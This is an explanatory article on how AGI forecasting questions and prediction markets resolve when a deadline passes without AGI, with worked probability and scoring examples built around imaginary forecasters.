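# How AGI forecasting questions resolve when AGI has not arrived by the deadline

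## The possible outcomes when a deadline passes without AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Nobody knows when such a system will arrive, but many people publish estimates. Forecasting websites collect probabilities from their users, betting markets produce prices that readers can treat as probabilities, and research groups survey experts.

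In October 2026, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 8 November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 among AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026. Some of the gap surely comes from definitions, since the survey's was very demanding. It required a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they thought 80% likely, while the Metaculus date has no such condition. To interpret either figure, readers need to know what happens to the forecast if the last date passes without AGI.

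### Questions, scores and bets

A forecasting question comes with written conditions for deciding its answer, called resolution criteria. The official answer is called the resolution. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question too ambiguous to use. A typical AGI question is *Will we get AGI before 2026?* on Manifold, a site where anyone can set up a market. It would resolve Yes if someone created and publicly announced a system with humanlike general ability before 1 January 2026.

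Metaculus users state probabilities directly. The site publishes the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Once a question resolves, the site scores each user on the probability they gave to what happened. Nobody has to stake money, though some tournaments offer cash prizes.

A prediction market's probability comes from trading. On Polymarket, one dollar creates a pair of shares, one Yes and one No. When the question resolves, the winning share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, so a Yes share trading at 65 cents implies a probability of about 65%. Kalshi also uses real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Someone who thinks Yes is 40% likely can expect to make 10 cents on average by buying a share at 30 cents, and such purchases push the price up towards 40 cents. If a question turns out to be flawed, a market has to decide what to do with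 the stakes it holds, whereas a scoring site can decline to score the question.

### Open, closed and resolved

A question opens when the platform starts accepting forecasts or trades, closes when the platform stops accepting them, and resolves when someone with the authority to do so declares the answer. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. On Manifold, the market's creator normally does.

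A question can close long before it resolves. Metaculus requires the close date to be at least an hour before the resolution date but allows it to be much earlier, and it warns that the resolution date on a question's page is often just an approximation. On Manifold, closing a market stops trading but does not resolve it, and the creator can reopen it with a new close date, even after a long gap. According to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, trading may stop before or after the event, and Kalshi pays out only after an official source has confirmed the result.

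The deadline in the question's wording decides the answer, and it is separate from the dates on which the question closes and resolves. A question on whether AGI will arrive before 1 January 2031 might close in June 2030 and resolve in February 2031, after the administrators have checked the evidence. If a laboratory announces AGI in September 2030, the answer is Yes, although by then nobody can forecast or trade on the question.

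That example is a deadline question, a yes-or-no question about whether an event will happen before a stated date. It can resolve Yes at any time before then, but it can resolve No only after the deadline, unless the event becomes impossible sooner. A date question is about when the event will happen. Forecasters answer it with a probability distribution over dates, and a market can do much the same with a separate price for each year.

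Every date question has a range that ends at the last date it can record exactly. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), written by Matthew Barnett, that date is in late December 2199. The range has an open upper bound, so forecasters can also put probability on anything beyond it. In February 2025 they put 1.7% there. Metaculus uses closed bounds, which don't allow this, only for questions whose answer cannot fall outside the range.

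### What can happen at the deadline

If the date arrives and AGI has not, one of four things follows.

- The question resolves No. This is the ordinary outcome for a deadline question. Metaculus users had one on whether OpenAI would claim that its model GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of release, and it ended this way.
- The question resolves as later than the end of the range. Date questions with an open upper bound do this. Metaculus applied the rule to a question on when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, because none had flown by 29 March 2022, the last date in the range.
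- The question stays open. Manifold advises creators to consider extending the close date if a market has closed and no resolution is in sight.
- The platform cancels the question. Manifold calls this N/A and returns the stakes; Metaculus leaves the forecasts unscored.

Some markets can also resolve to a value between yes and no. Manifold lets creators resolve a market to a percentage, and some Kalshi markets settle at a last fair price or at 50-50.

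A No resolution establishes only that AGI, as the question's criteria define it, did not arrive by the deadline. Someone who expected AGI a year later and someone who thinks it impossible would both have bet on No and won.

These rules are especially likely to affect AGI questions because AGI may never arrive and many of the deadlines are distant. Distant deadlines tie up bettors' money for years, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. People also dispute what would count as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that there is no agreed definition, that some commentators deny AGI is possible, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested some current models may already have reached a kind of AGI.

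### One forecaster's belief

Ruth is an imaginary forecaster. At the end of 2026, she believes the following about AGI, under one fixed definition, and spreads her probability evenly between the dates.

| By the end of | Probability that AGI has arrived | Added since the previous row | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2030 | 40% | 30 points | 10 points |
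| 2035 | 60% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 2049 | 75% | 15 points | about 1.1 points |
| 2079 | 85% | 10 points | about 0.3 points |
| Ever | 90% | 5 points | no dates given |

The remaining 10% is her probability that AGI never arrives.

The second column gives the cumulative probability F(t), Ruth's probability that AGI has arrived by date t. Each value is also her answer to a deadline question. For example, her probability that AGI will arrive before 1 January 2031 is F(end of 2030), or 40%. Subtracting one value from another gives her probability that AGI arrives between those two dates, which is 60 − 40 = 20% for the years 2031 to 2035.

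Her median year is when F(t) reaches 50%. F(t) is 40% at the end of 2030 and rises 4 points a year after that, so it reaches 50% in the middle of 2033. She thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as not. The other 50% includes her 10% probability that AGI never arrives, so her median is later than it would be if she counted only the outcomes in which AGI arrives.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that something else is the case. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the condition. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. Ruth had given that outcome a 60% chance, including a 20% chance that AGI would arrive in the next five years. If she has learned nothing else, her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is now 20/60, or 33%. It was 60% before (40% for AGI by the end of 2030 plus 20% for the next five years), and it fell only because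 the years through 2030 have been ruled out.

If we assume that AGI arrives at some point, Ruth's probability that it comes by the end of 2030 becomes 40/90, or about 44%. Her median also changes. It is now the date when F(t) reaches 45%, half of 90%, which is the end of March 2032. Ruth can therefore honestly give two medians more than a year apart, and either could appear in a headline.

The experts' year of 2050 is a conditional median of this sort. Taking the survey's two medians at face value, the plain probability of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50% = 40%, so the plain median must fall later than 2050. The calculation is rough, since the middle answer to one question and the middle answer to another need not come from the same person. (The survey in fact counted AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agreed that it had.)

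Platforms can also ask conditional questions, such as "If X happens, will Y happen?" If X does not happen, Metaculus annuls the question and does not score it. A market has to refund the bets, and Alexander (2026) cites this in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as one reason markets have been slow to try conditional questions.

The mean year is the average of the possible years, each weighted by its probability. Ruth does not have a plain mean, because never is not a year and cannot go into an average. She can work one out on the condition that AGI arrives by the end of 2079, which she thinks 85% likely. Take the midpoint of each stretch in the table, count in years from the start of 2027, and weight by the points added:

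(10 × 0.5 + 30 × 2.5 + 20 × 6.5 + 15 × 16 + 10 × 38) / 85 ≈ 9.8

The mean is October 2036, about five years later than her median of August 2031 on the same condition. The gap comes from the 10 points of probability after 2049. How late they fall affects the mean but not the median, and they contribute nearly half of the total in the bracket.

The final 5 points of probability, after 2079, distort the mean even more. If the arrival years they cover average 2100, Ruth's mean year given that AGI ever arrives is 2040, and if they average 2200, it is 2045. Her conditional median is the end of March 2032 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer medians for a forecast with such a long tail.

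### Why an honest forecast scores best

These numbers are worth publishing only if forecasters can't gain by misstating their beliefs. Whether they can depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score.

Under the most obvious scoring rule, your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened. Ruth believes that AGI before 2031 is 40% likely. If she forecasts 40%, she scores 0.4 on a Yes and 0.6 on a No, so her expected score is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. If she forecasts 0%, she scores 0 on a Yes and 1 on a No, so her expected score is 0.60. The rule therefore rewards her for forecasting 0% instead of what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a die, where someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance does better on average by saying 5%.

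A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to report a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The oldest example is the Brier score of 1950, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

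Here is what Ruth can expect on average from each rule, given her belief of 40%.

| She states | Obvious rule (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.75 |

The Brier score gives Ruth the lowest expected penalty when she states the probability she believes, 40%. If she states 50% instead, her penalty falls by 0.11 (from 0.36 to 0.25) if AGI arrives in time and rises by 0.09 (from 0.16 to 0.25) if it does not. The decrease is larger, but she thinks it has only a 40% chance of happening, while the increase has a 60% chance, so her expected penalty goes up by 0.01. In general, her expected penalty for stating p is 0.24 + (p − 0.4)², which is lowest when p is 0.4.

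This holds on average but not on every question. Metaculus's Baseline score is logarithmic, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and reports 80% gets +68 for a Yes and −132 for a No, for an expected score of +28. Reporting 99% instead would earn +99 for a Yes, but the expected score would be −34. After a single Yes, the forecaster who exaggerated looks better, and it takes many resolved questions to show otherwise.

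A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating their probability that the question will resolve Yes, which may differ from their probability of AGI. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that, if it doesn't, the administrators will accept some lesser system and resolve the question Yes. Her honest forecast on the question is then 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 46%.

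## Yes-or-no questions that resolve No at the deadline

Most deadline questions resolve No by default. They resolve Yes only if someone can show, from sources the rules accept, that the event happened by the deadline. To resolve a question No, the resolver only has to look for qualifying evidence and find none. They don't have to prove that AGI doesn't exist, which would be very hard.

How a question resolves therefore depends heavily on what counts as a Yes. People disagree about what AGI is, so question writers often ask whether a company or a government has announced it, which is easier to check.

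### Announcements by companies

Polymarket and Kalshi run contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Polymarket's deadline is 31 December 2026, and if someone requests a resolution before the result is known, the answer can be "too early". Around the end of 2025, the news site The Information reported that the two markets gave an 11% to 15% chance of such an announcement in 2026.

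Kalshi offers several deadlines, the latest at the end of 2029. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi's markets, gives the one-sentence rule on its page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The contract resolves Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and Kalshi uses OpenAI as its only source for the outcome. The rule doesn't define AGI, so the outcome depends on how OpenAI uses the term.

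The sentence is slightly ambiguous because "by Dec 31, 2029" could apply to the announcement or to the attaining. The natural reading is that the announcement itself must come by the deadline. But if OpenAI announced in January 2030 that it had attained AGI in December 2029, a trader holding Yes shares could argue for a payout.

Kalshi has a separate contract on whether any company will announce AGI, and its rules are much stricter about wording. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives them in full. The company must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. Kalshi checks the claim against US securities filings, the company itself and 19 news organisations. The announcement must also come after the market opened, so a company that claimed AGI earlier would have to repeat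 the claim.

Two statements in the late summer of 2026 came close to qualifying for a Yes. In one, on an earnings call on 26 August, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that for many tasks "we" could claim to have achieved AGI already, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). An earnings call is an official occasion, and Huang spoke specifically of achieving AGI. But "for many tasks" limits the claim, while AGI is meant to be general, and "we" could mean the whole industry, so Kalshi would have good grounds for refusing to count the statement.

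The other came from OpenAI. On 3 September it released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

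It is debatable whether OpenAI announced AGI that day. Brockman is its president, he was speaking at its own briefing, and the headline on Fried's article attributes his closing words to the company. But he stated a personal belief and sidestepped the question about a formal declaration. The any-company rules require an official and explicit statement, so they should exclude his remarks. Kalshi's one-sentence rule for OpenAI contains neither "official" nor "explicit", which leaves more room for argument.

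Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. If so, prices on these contracts partly reflect traders' guesses about publicity, and a company might claim to have AGI well before it does. Brockman's caution is some evidence against this, since he had an obvious opportunity to make the claim formally and didn't take it.

### A declaration by a government

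The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND, asked about a different kind of announcement. Its question *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has …* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and was due to close at its deadline, midnight Washington time at the end of 31 July 2026.

The question would have resolved Yes only if a government representative had declared, in an official capacity, that their government or an organisation based in or affiliated with their country had achieved AGI. The declaration had to use the term itself and be a formal announcement or major claim. An American official's statement that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have counted, but a French official's statement that the United States had achieved it would not. A remark that a system "could be AGI" would not have counted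 either. Claims by companies didn't count, so remarks like Huang's and Brockman's would have made no difference even if made before the deadline.

The criteria also make the answer depend on when the government declares AGI, regardless of when it says the system was built. Kalshi's OpenAI rule leaves this point unclear. If a laboratory had built AGI in June and its government had declared it in August, the question would have resolved No.

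RAND advised forecasters to consider political incentives as well as technical progress, because a government's declaration decides the question even if experts disagree with it. For example, if a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by the deadline, and a 20% chance that a government would then declare it in time, the probability of reaching Yes that way is only 2%. Any probability above 2% would have to come from the chance that a government declares AGI prematurely.

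### What No leaves open

These questions can resolve No if there is no AGI, if AGI exists but nobody has announced it in the required words, or if AGI or its announcement arrives the day after the deadline.

Suppose Ruth, who sees a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, is forecasting whether any company will announce it by then. She thinks there is a 70% chance of a qualifying announcement before the deadline if AGI arrives in time, and a 25% chance that some company will claim it anyway if it doesn't. Her probabilities for the four possible outcomes are as follows.

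| Situation at the end of 2030 | Ruth's probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists and a company has announced it | 40% × 70% = 28% | Yes |
| AGI does not exist but a company has claimed it | 60% × 25% = 15% | Yes |
| AGI exists without a qualifying announcement | 40% × 30% = 12% | No |
| No AGI and no claim, but AGI arrives later | 50% × 75% = 37.5% | No |
| No AGI and no claim, and AGI never arrives | 10% × 75% = 7.5% | No |

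Her forecast is 28% + 15% = 43%. Omar gives AGI only a 10% chance by the end of 2030, but he trusts companies less than Ruth does and puts the chance of a false claim at 40%. He agrees with her about the 70%, so his forecast is 10% × 70% + 90% × 40%, which is also 43%. They would publish the same number even though Ruth thinks AGI is four times as likely as Omar does.

They would also draw different conclusions from a No. Ruth gave No a 57% chance, including 12 percentage points for AGI that nobody had announced. If the question resolves No and she has learned nothing else, she should think there is a 12/57, or 21%, chance that AGI already exists. For Omar, the chance is 3/57, or about 5%.

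Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI in an interview released in August, according to 新智元. If OpenAI met that date but announced the result on New Year's Day 2027, Polymarket's contract would resolve No. Missing a deadline by a few years is far more likely than missing it by exactly one day. In Ruth's case, 15 of the 37.5 points for a later arrival fall between 2031 and 2035.

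When a question depends on a test, the test might also never be held. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on Long Bets, a site for long-range predictions where the winnings go to charity. Kapor predicted that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Under the rules they agreed on, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so someone has to organise 24 hours of interviews.

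On a plain reading of Kapor's prediction, he wins if the test never takes place, even if a machine could have passed it easily, because no computer will have done so. Kurzweil can guard against this by arranging a test before the deadline, but someone holding Yes on Kalshi can't make OpenAI announce anything.

### Reading a distribution from successive deadlines

Contracts with the same wording but different deadlines each give a point on the market's F(t). Readers can subtract neighbouring prices, as they can with the rows of Ruth's table.

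In June 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance of any company announcing AGI at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

| Period of first announcement | Probability | Chance if there has been none before |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to the end of 2028 | 64% | 64% |
| 2029 | 71 − 64 = 7% | 7/36 = 19% |
| 2030 | 73 − 71 = 2% | 2/29 = 7% |
| After 2030, or never | 100 − 73 = 27% | no deadline |

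The subtraction corresponds to a trade that anyone could make. Ignoring fees, a trader buys a Yes share on "before 2031" for 73 cents and a No share on "before 2030" for 29 cents, for a total of $1.02. If a company announces AGI before 2030, only the Yes share pays a dollar. If no company does so before 2031, only the No share pays a dollar. If the first announcement comes during 2030, both shares pay a dollar. The trader always gets at least a dollar back, and so has in effect paid 2 cents to bet that the first announcement will come during 2030.

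This trade also keeps the "before 2030" contract from staying more expensive than the "before 2031" contract. An announcement before 2030 is also an announcement before 2031, so it can't be more likely. If "before 2031" fell to 69 cents while "before 2030" stayed at 71, the same pair of shares would cost 98 cents and still return at least a dollar, and traders would buy it until the gap closed.

The last column of the table is harder to believe. The prices imply a chance of about one in three per year for the first two and a half years, then 19% for 2029 and 7% for 2030. Traders may really have expected this drop. Companies willing to use the word AGI may do so quite soon, and if none has by 2030, the ones that remain may be the ones that avoid it. But a two-cent gap is weak evidence for this explanation, since an out-of-date quote or the cost of tying up money until 2031 could also produce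 it.

At these prices, the median date of an announcement is before 2029. Spreading the 64 points evenly puts it at about May 2028, though the prices don't support an even spread over any other. The 27% at the end has no dates attached, so we can't use these contracts to calculate a mean or to separate the chance of an announcement in 2032 from the chance that there is never one.

Kalshi's April 2026 prices for OpenAI alone were lower, at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. That gives 15 points to the rest of 2026, 11 to 2027, and 18 to 2028 and 2029 together. The remaining 56% falls after the last deadline, and so does the median, so these contracts don't show when it is.

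For an announcement before 2030, the any-company price was 27 points higher than the OpenAI price. The difference is roughly the probability that some other company announces AGI by then and OpenAI doesn't. The estimate is rough because the prices are two months apart and the two contracts have different rules. Subtracting a Polymarket price from a Kalshi one is unsafe for the same reason. The result would look like a probability for a particular year, but part of it might come from the difference in wording.

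### What waiting does to a forecast

Ruth's 40% for the end of 2030 will not stay at 40%, even if she never changes her mind about anything. Suppose AGI has not arrived by some date t before the deadline T. The possibilities that remain had probability 1 − F(t), and those in which AGI still arrives by the deadline had probability F(T) − F(t). Dividing the second by the first gives her new probability:

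P(AGI by T, given none by t) = (F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

A forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, her probability for the end of 2030 becomes (40 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 33%. Her probability of No rises from 60% to 60/90, or 67%. The divisor is the probability she had given to AGI not arriving by the end of 2027. Because that is at most one, waiting can only lower a deadline forecast or leave it unchanged.

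The table applies the formula to each of the next four years, on the assumption that AGI doesn't arrive and Ruth learns nothing else.

| At the end of | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI by the end of 2035 | AGI ever | Ruth's median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 60% | 90% | 2033 |
| 2027 | 33% | 56% | 89% | 2034 |
| 2028 | 25% | 50% | 88% | 2035 |
| 2029 | 14% | 43% | 86% | 2040 |
| 2030 | 0% | 33% | 83% | 2045 |

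Over the same four years, Ruth's probability that AGI ever arrives falls by only 7 points, though someone who followed only the first column would think she had lost faith in it. Her median moves back by about 12 years, which looks even more like a change of mind. It moves because she had put a lot of probability on the years before 2031. Once those years have passed without AGI, the first half of her remaining probability extends well into the 2040s.

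How a forecaster spreads the probability over time also matters. Ruth spread her 40 points evenly over four years. For someone who put all 40 on 2030, F(t) would be zero until then, so their forecast would still be 40% on the last day of 2029.

None of this gives a trader a way to profit by betting against Ruth. If she sets the price at 40 cents at the end of 2026, she believes there is a 90% chance that it will fall to 33.3 cents a year later and a 10% chance that AGI will arrive and the share will be worth a dollar. The average is 0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 100 = 40 cents, the same as the starting price. A price that reflects her beliefs will drift down in most years and occasionally jump to 100 cents.

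Opinion has changed if the new price or forecast differs from the one that waiting alone would have produced. If Ruth's forecast falls from 40% to 36% by the end of 2027, she has become more optimistic, because waiting alone would have lowered it to 33%. If it stayed at 40% all year, she would have become even more optimistic.

The OpenAI contracts are a real but approximate example. The top of the range that The Information reported for an announcement in 2026 was 15%. If that probability is spread evenly over the year, it should have fallen to about 12% by the end of March with no announcement. Kalshi's price in April was 15%. Although the price had hardly moved, traders seem to have come to think an announcement in the remaining months was more likely than before. With no change of opinion and no announcement, the original 15% would fall to about 1% by 5 December, when 26 days remain.

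A real year brings other news about AI, such as models improving or disappointing, and forecasters should respond to that too. The formula only isolates the part of a forecast's movement that comes from time passing.

### What one No says about a 40% forecast

Suppose Ruth gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If the year ends without AGI, the question resolves No. She had given that outcome a 60% chance, so the result doesn't show that her forecast was wrong.

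The result counts slightly against Ruth, who gave No a 60% chance. A forecaster who said 10% gave No a 90% chance, which is 1.5 times as high. Anyone who had thought the two equally credible beforehand should now favour the second forecaster by 60% to 40%. The result counts much more heavily against a forecaster who said 95%, and so gave No only a 5% chance, one-twelfth of Ruth's figure.

No resolutions at successive deadlines overlap, so they shouldn't be counted as separate failures. Ruth's probabilities for AGI by the end of 2028, 2029 and 2030 are 20%, 30% and 40%. She therefore gives a 60% chance that all three questions resolve No, because if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, it can't have arrived by either of the earlier dates. Multiplying 80%, 70% and 60% would wrongly put that chance at 34%, because it treats the three outcomes as independent.

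## Date questions that resolve as later than the last date

A date question can replace a series of deadline questions, because the share of a forecaster's probability curve before any date is their probability that AGI arrives by then. But forecasters also need a way to assign probability to AGI arriving after the last date in the range, or never.

### Open and closed ends

Metaculus' *FAQ* uses a candidate's share of the vote to show when a range needs open ends, which let forecasters put probability outside it. A range from 0 to 100% should have closed ends because no result can fall outside it, but a range from 30 to 70% should have open ends, even if a result outside it is unlikely. By this standard, any date question about AGI needs an open upper end.

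The site introduced open ends as a way to combine date questions with "will happen by" questions. If an AGI question's range ends in 2079, the probability a forecaster places beyond the range is also their probability that a deadline question with the same date would resolve No.

An event can still happen after a question resolves as later than its last date, so Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* goes too far in saying that such a resolution "can be considered 'never.'" For example, Metaculus resolved a question on when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly as later than 29 March 2022, and one flew about a year later, in April 2023. The document is right that every resolution after the last date earns the same points. A forecaster who expected a year's delay and one who expected SpaceX to abandon the rocket would have received the same credit for putting 30% beyond the last date, although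 only the first was right about the booster.

At first, forecasters couldn't directly choose how much probability to put after the last date. They drew a single bell-shaped curve, and the site calculated how much of it fell past that date. They can now combine up to five curves and give each a weight. Ruth puts 15% beyond 2079, made up of 5% for a later arrival and 10% for no arrival at all. She could cover her expected arrival dates with curves whose weights add up to 85%, and place one more curve, with a weight of 15%, past the end of the range. If forecasters don't set this probability deliberately, it depends on the width of their curve.

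### How Metaculus scores probability beyond the end

If AGI arrives within the question's date range, Metaculus scores the forecast using the logarithm of its probability density on that date, which is the height of the forecaster's curve there. If the range ends first, Metaculus instead scores the total probability the forecaster placed after the last date, as it would score a yes-or-no question.

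Inside the range: log score = ln(density on the date AGI arrives)

Beyond the range: log score = ln(total probability of a later date or never)

Metaculus measures density relative to the width of the range, so a forecast spread evenly from one end to the other has a density of 1 everywhere. It also adds 0.01 to the density on every date, so that forecasters who ruled out the date AGI arrived don't score minus infinity. The example below leaves out this addition.

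Suppose the range is the 53 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2079. Ruth gives 4% to each year from 2031 to 2035, so her density in 2033 is 0.04 × 53 = 2.12. Ines gives the years in the range the same relative probabilities as Ruth does, but leaves only 2% for anything later. She therefore spreads 98% over the range where Ruth spreads 85%, so her density in 2033 is 2.12 × 98/85 = 2.44.

| What happens | Ruth (15% beyond 2079) | Ines (2% beyond 2079) |
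|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2033 | ln 2.12 = 0.75 | ln 2.44 = 0.89 |
| No AGI by the end of 2079 | ln 0.15 = −1.90 | ln 0.02 = −3.91 |

Ines's log score beats Ruth's by 0.14 if AGI arrives in any year before 2080, and trails it by 2.01 if AGI doesn't arrive in time. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average of everyone else's. If Ruth and Ines were the only two forecasters and never changed their forecasts, Ines's Peer score would be 14 if AGI arrived in time and -201 if it didn't. Her forecast has a better expected score than Ruth's only if the chance of reaching 2080 without AGI is below about 7%. Ruth thinks the chance is 15%, so she maximizes her expected score by forecasting 15%.

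Nobody receives the scores in the bottom row until 2080. Before then, forecasters are scored only if AGI arrives, and in that case Ines gets the better score. The scoring rule is proper over the whole life of the question, but a forecaster who cares about their ranking over the next twenty years has a small incentive to put too little probability after the last date.

### What a closed end forces a forecaster to say

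With a closed end at 2079, Ruth could not record her 15%. She would have to say that AGI is certain to arrive before 2080, because Metaculus requires the cumulative probability to be 1 at a closed upper end, as Sylvain Chevalier explained in *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, a GitHub discussion opened by jkraybill.

She could do this in two ways. If she scaled up her probabilities inside the range until they added to 100%, her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would rise from 40% to 47%, and her median would move from the middle of 2033 to August 2031. If she added the missing 15% to the last year, her early probabilities and her median would stay the same, but she would be giving AGI about a 15% chance of arriving in 2079, although she thinks the chance is about 0.3%.

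Which of these would score better depends on what Metaculus would do if AGI had not arrived by 2080. If it annulled the question, it would score forecasters only in the cases where AGI had arrived, so Ruth should scale up her other probabilities. If it recorded the last date as the answer, she should put the 15% on that date. The rules of a closed question about AGI therefore have to specify what happens if AGI has not arrived by the last date, even though the question's range excludes that outcome.

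The distortion is worse for a sceptic. Omar gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance by the end of 2079, with the extra 30 points spread evenly over the 49 years between. If the question's date range is open-ended, his median is "later than 2079". If the range is closed and he scales his probabilities up to total 100%, his median is the date by which his real probability reaches 20%, in the spring of 2047. Readers would think he expects AGI in 2047, although he sees a 60% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2079.

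A cap can also be too low when the question is about a quantity. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, capped the answers to one of his survey questions at $3 trillion. A good number of respondents thought the value would reach or pass that figure by 2030, and he later wrote that he should probably have set the cap higher. Readers can't tell whether someone who answered at the cap expected a little more than $3 trillion or ten times as much.

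### Metaculus question 5121

Barnett's question on the first general AI system, number 5121 on Metaculus, has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. Daniel Reeves summarised the criteria for Barnett's question on the page of his competing Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* A single system has to meet all of them.

- Pass a long Turing test in which the judges are experts and everyone is trying to catch the machine out.
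- Assemble a model car from the instructions that a person would get.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The question can resolve without anyone running these tests, whereas Kapor's bet against Kurzweil depends on somebody organising one. The question's text, as copied on Manifold, allows three routes to a resolution. Someone can demonstrate the system, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when a description of the system and its abilities first became public. If the committee voted in 2032 that a system publicly described in 2030 met the criteria, the question would resolve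 to the date in 2030.

The forecasts have changed a lot in two years. The table draws on copies of Barnett's question and on Metaculus listings. Forecasters put a quarter of their probability before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper quartile.

| When | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Beyond 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
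| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1.7% |
| End of October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | not shown |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | not shown |

Between June and early December 2026, the median on Barnett's question moved almost three years earlier, from February 2033 to 15 April 2030. The passage of time without AGI would by itself have pushed the median later, so forecasters in December expected AGI sooner than those in June had.

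The 1.7% covers every arrival after 25 December 2199, as well as no arrival at all. That is much lower than the roughly 20% chance that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave to AGI not arriving before 2100, though their definition was far more demanding. It is even lower than the 5% that Metaculus's benchmark "chance" forecast, which spreads its probability evenly over the range, puts beyond an open end.

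The figure is so low that it hardly affects the median. If forecasters had assumed that AGI would arrive by 2199, their median in February 2025 would have been only a month or two earlier. Ruth leaves a 15% probability beyond 2079, so assuming that AGI arrives by then moves her median almost two years earlier.

It's not clear how much thought forecasters gave to the 1.7%. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) put a 1.3% probability on dates after 2100. Two months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets a lower standard for AGI than Barnett's question, had put 1.7% on dates after 2200. With a lower standard and an extra century, the probability should be much smaller. The two questions have different forecasters and different criteria, so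 the comparison isn't exact, but it looks as if many forecasters accepted whatever probability their curve left after the last date.

### The change of close date from 2199 to 2080

In mid-October 2025, Barnett's question still had a close date of 24 December 2199. By early 2026, the listed close date was in January 2080. There seems to be no public record of exactly when Metaculus made the change, why it did so, or how it handled existing forecasts. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, and says it typically notes them in the question's text and comments.

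The range used to end within about a day of the close date. If it still does, everything after January 2080 is now a single answer, "later than" the last date. A forecaster could previously distinguish AGI in 2150 from AGI that never arrives, because 2150 was inside the range, but now a forecast would earn the same score in either case.

Suppose that 3 of Ruth's 5 points for an arrival after 2079 fall before 2200 and 2 fall later. She would have had 12% beyond the end of the old range and has 15% beyond the end of the new one, although her views haven't changed. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing that the range had changed would conclude that she had become more sceptical.

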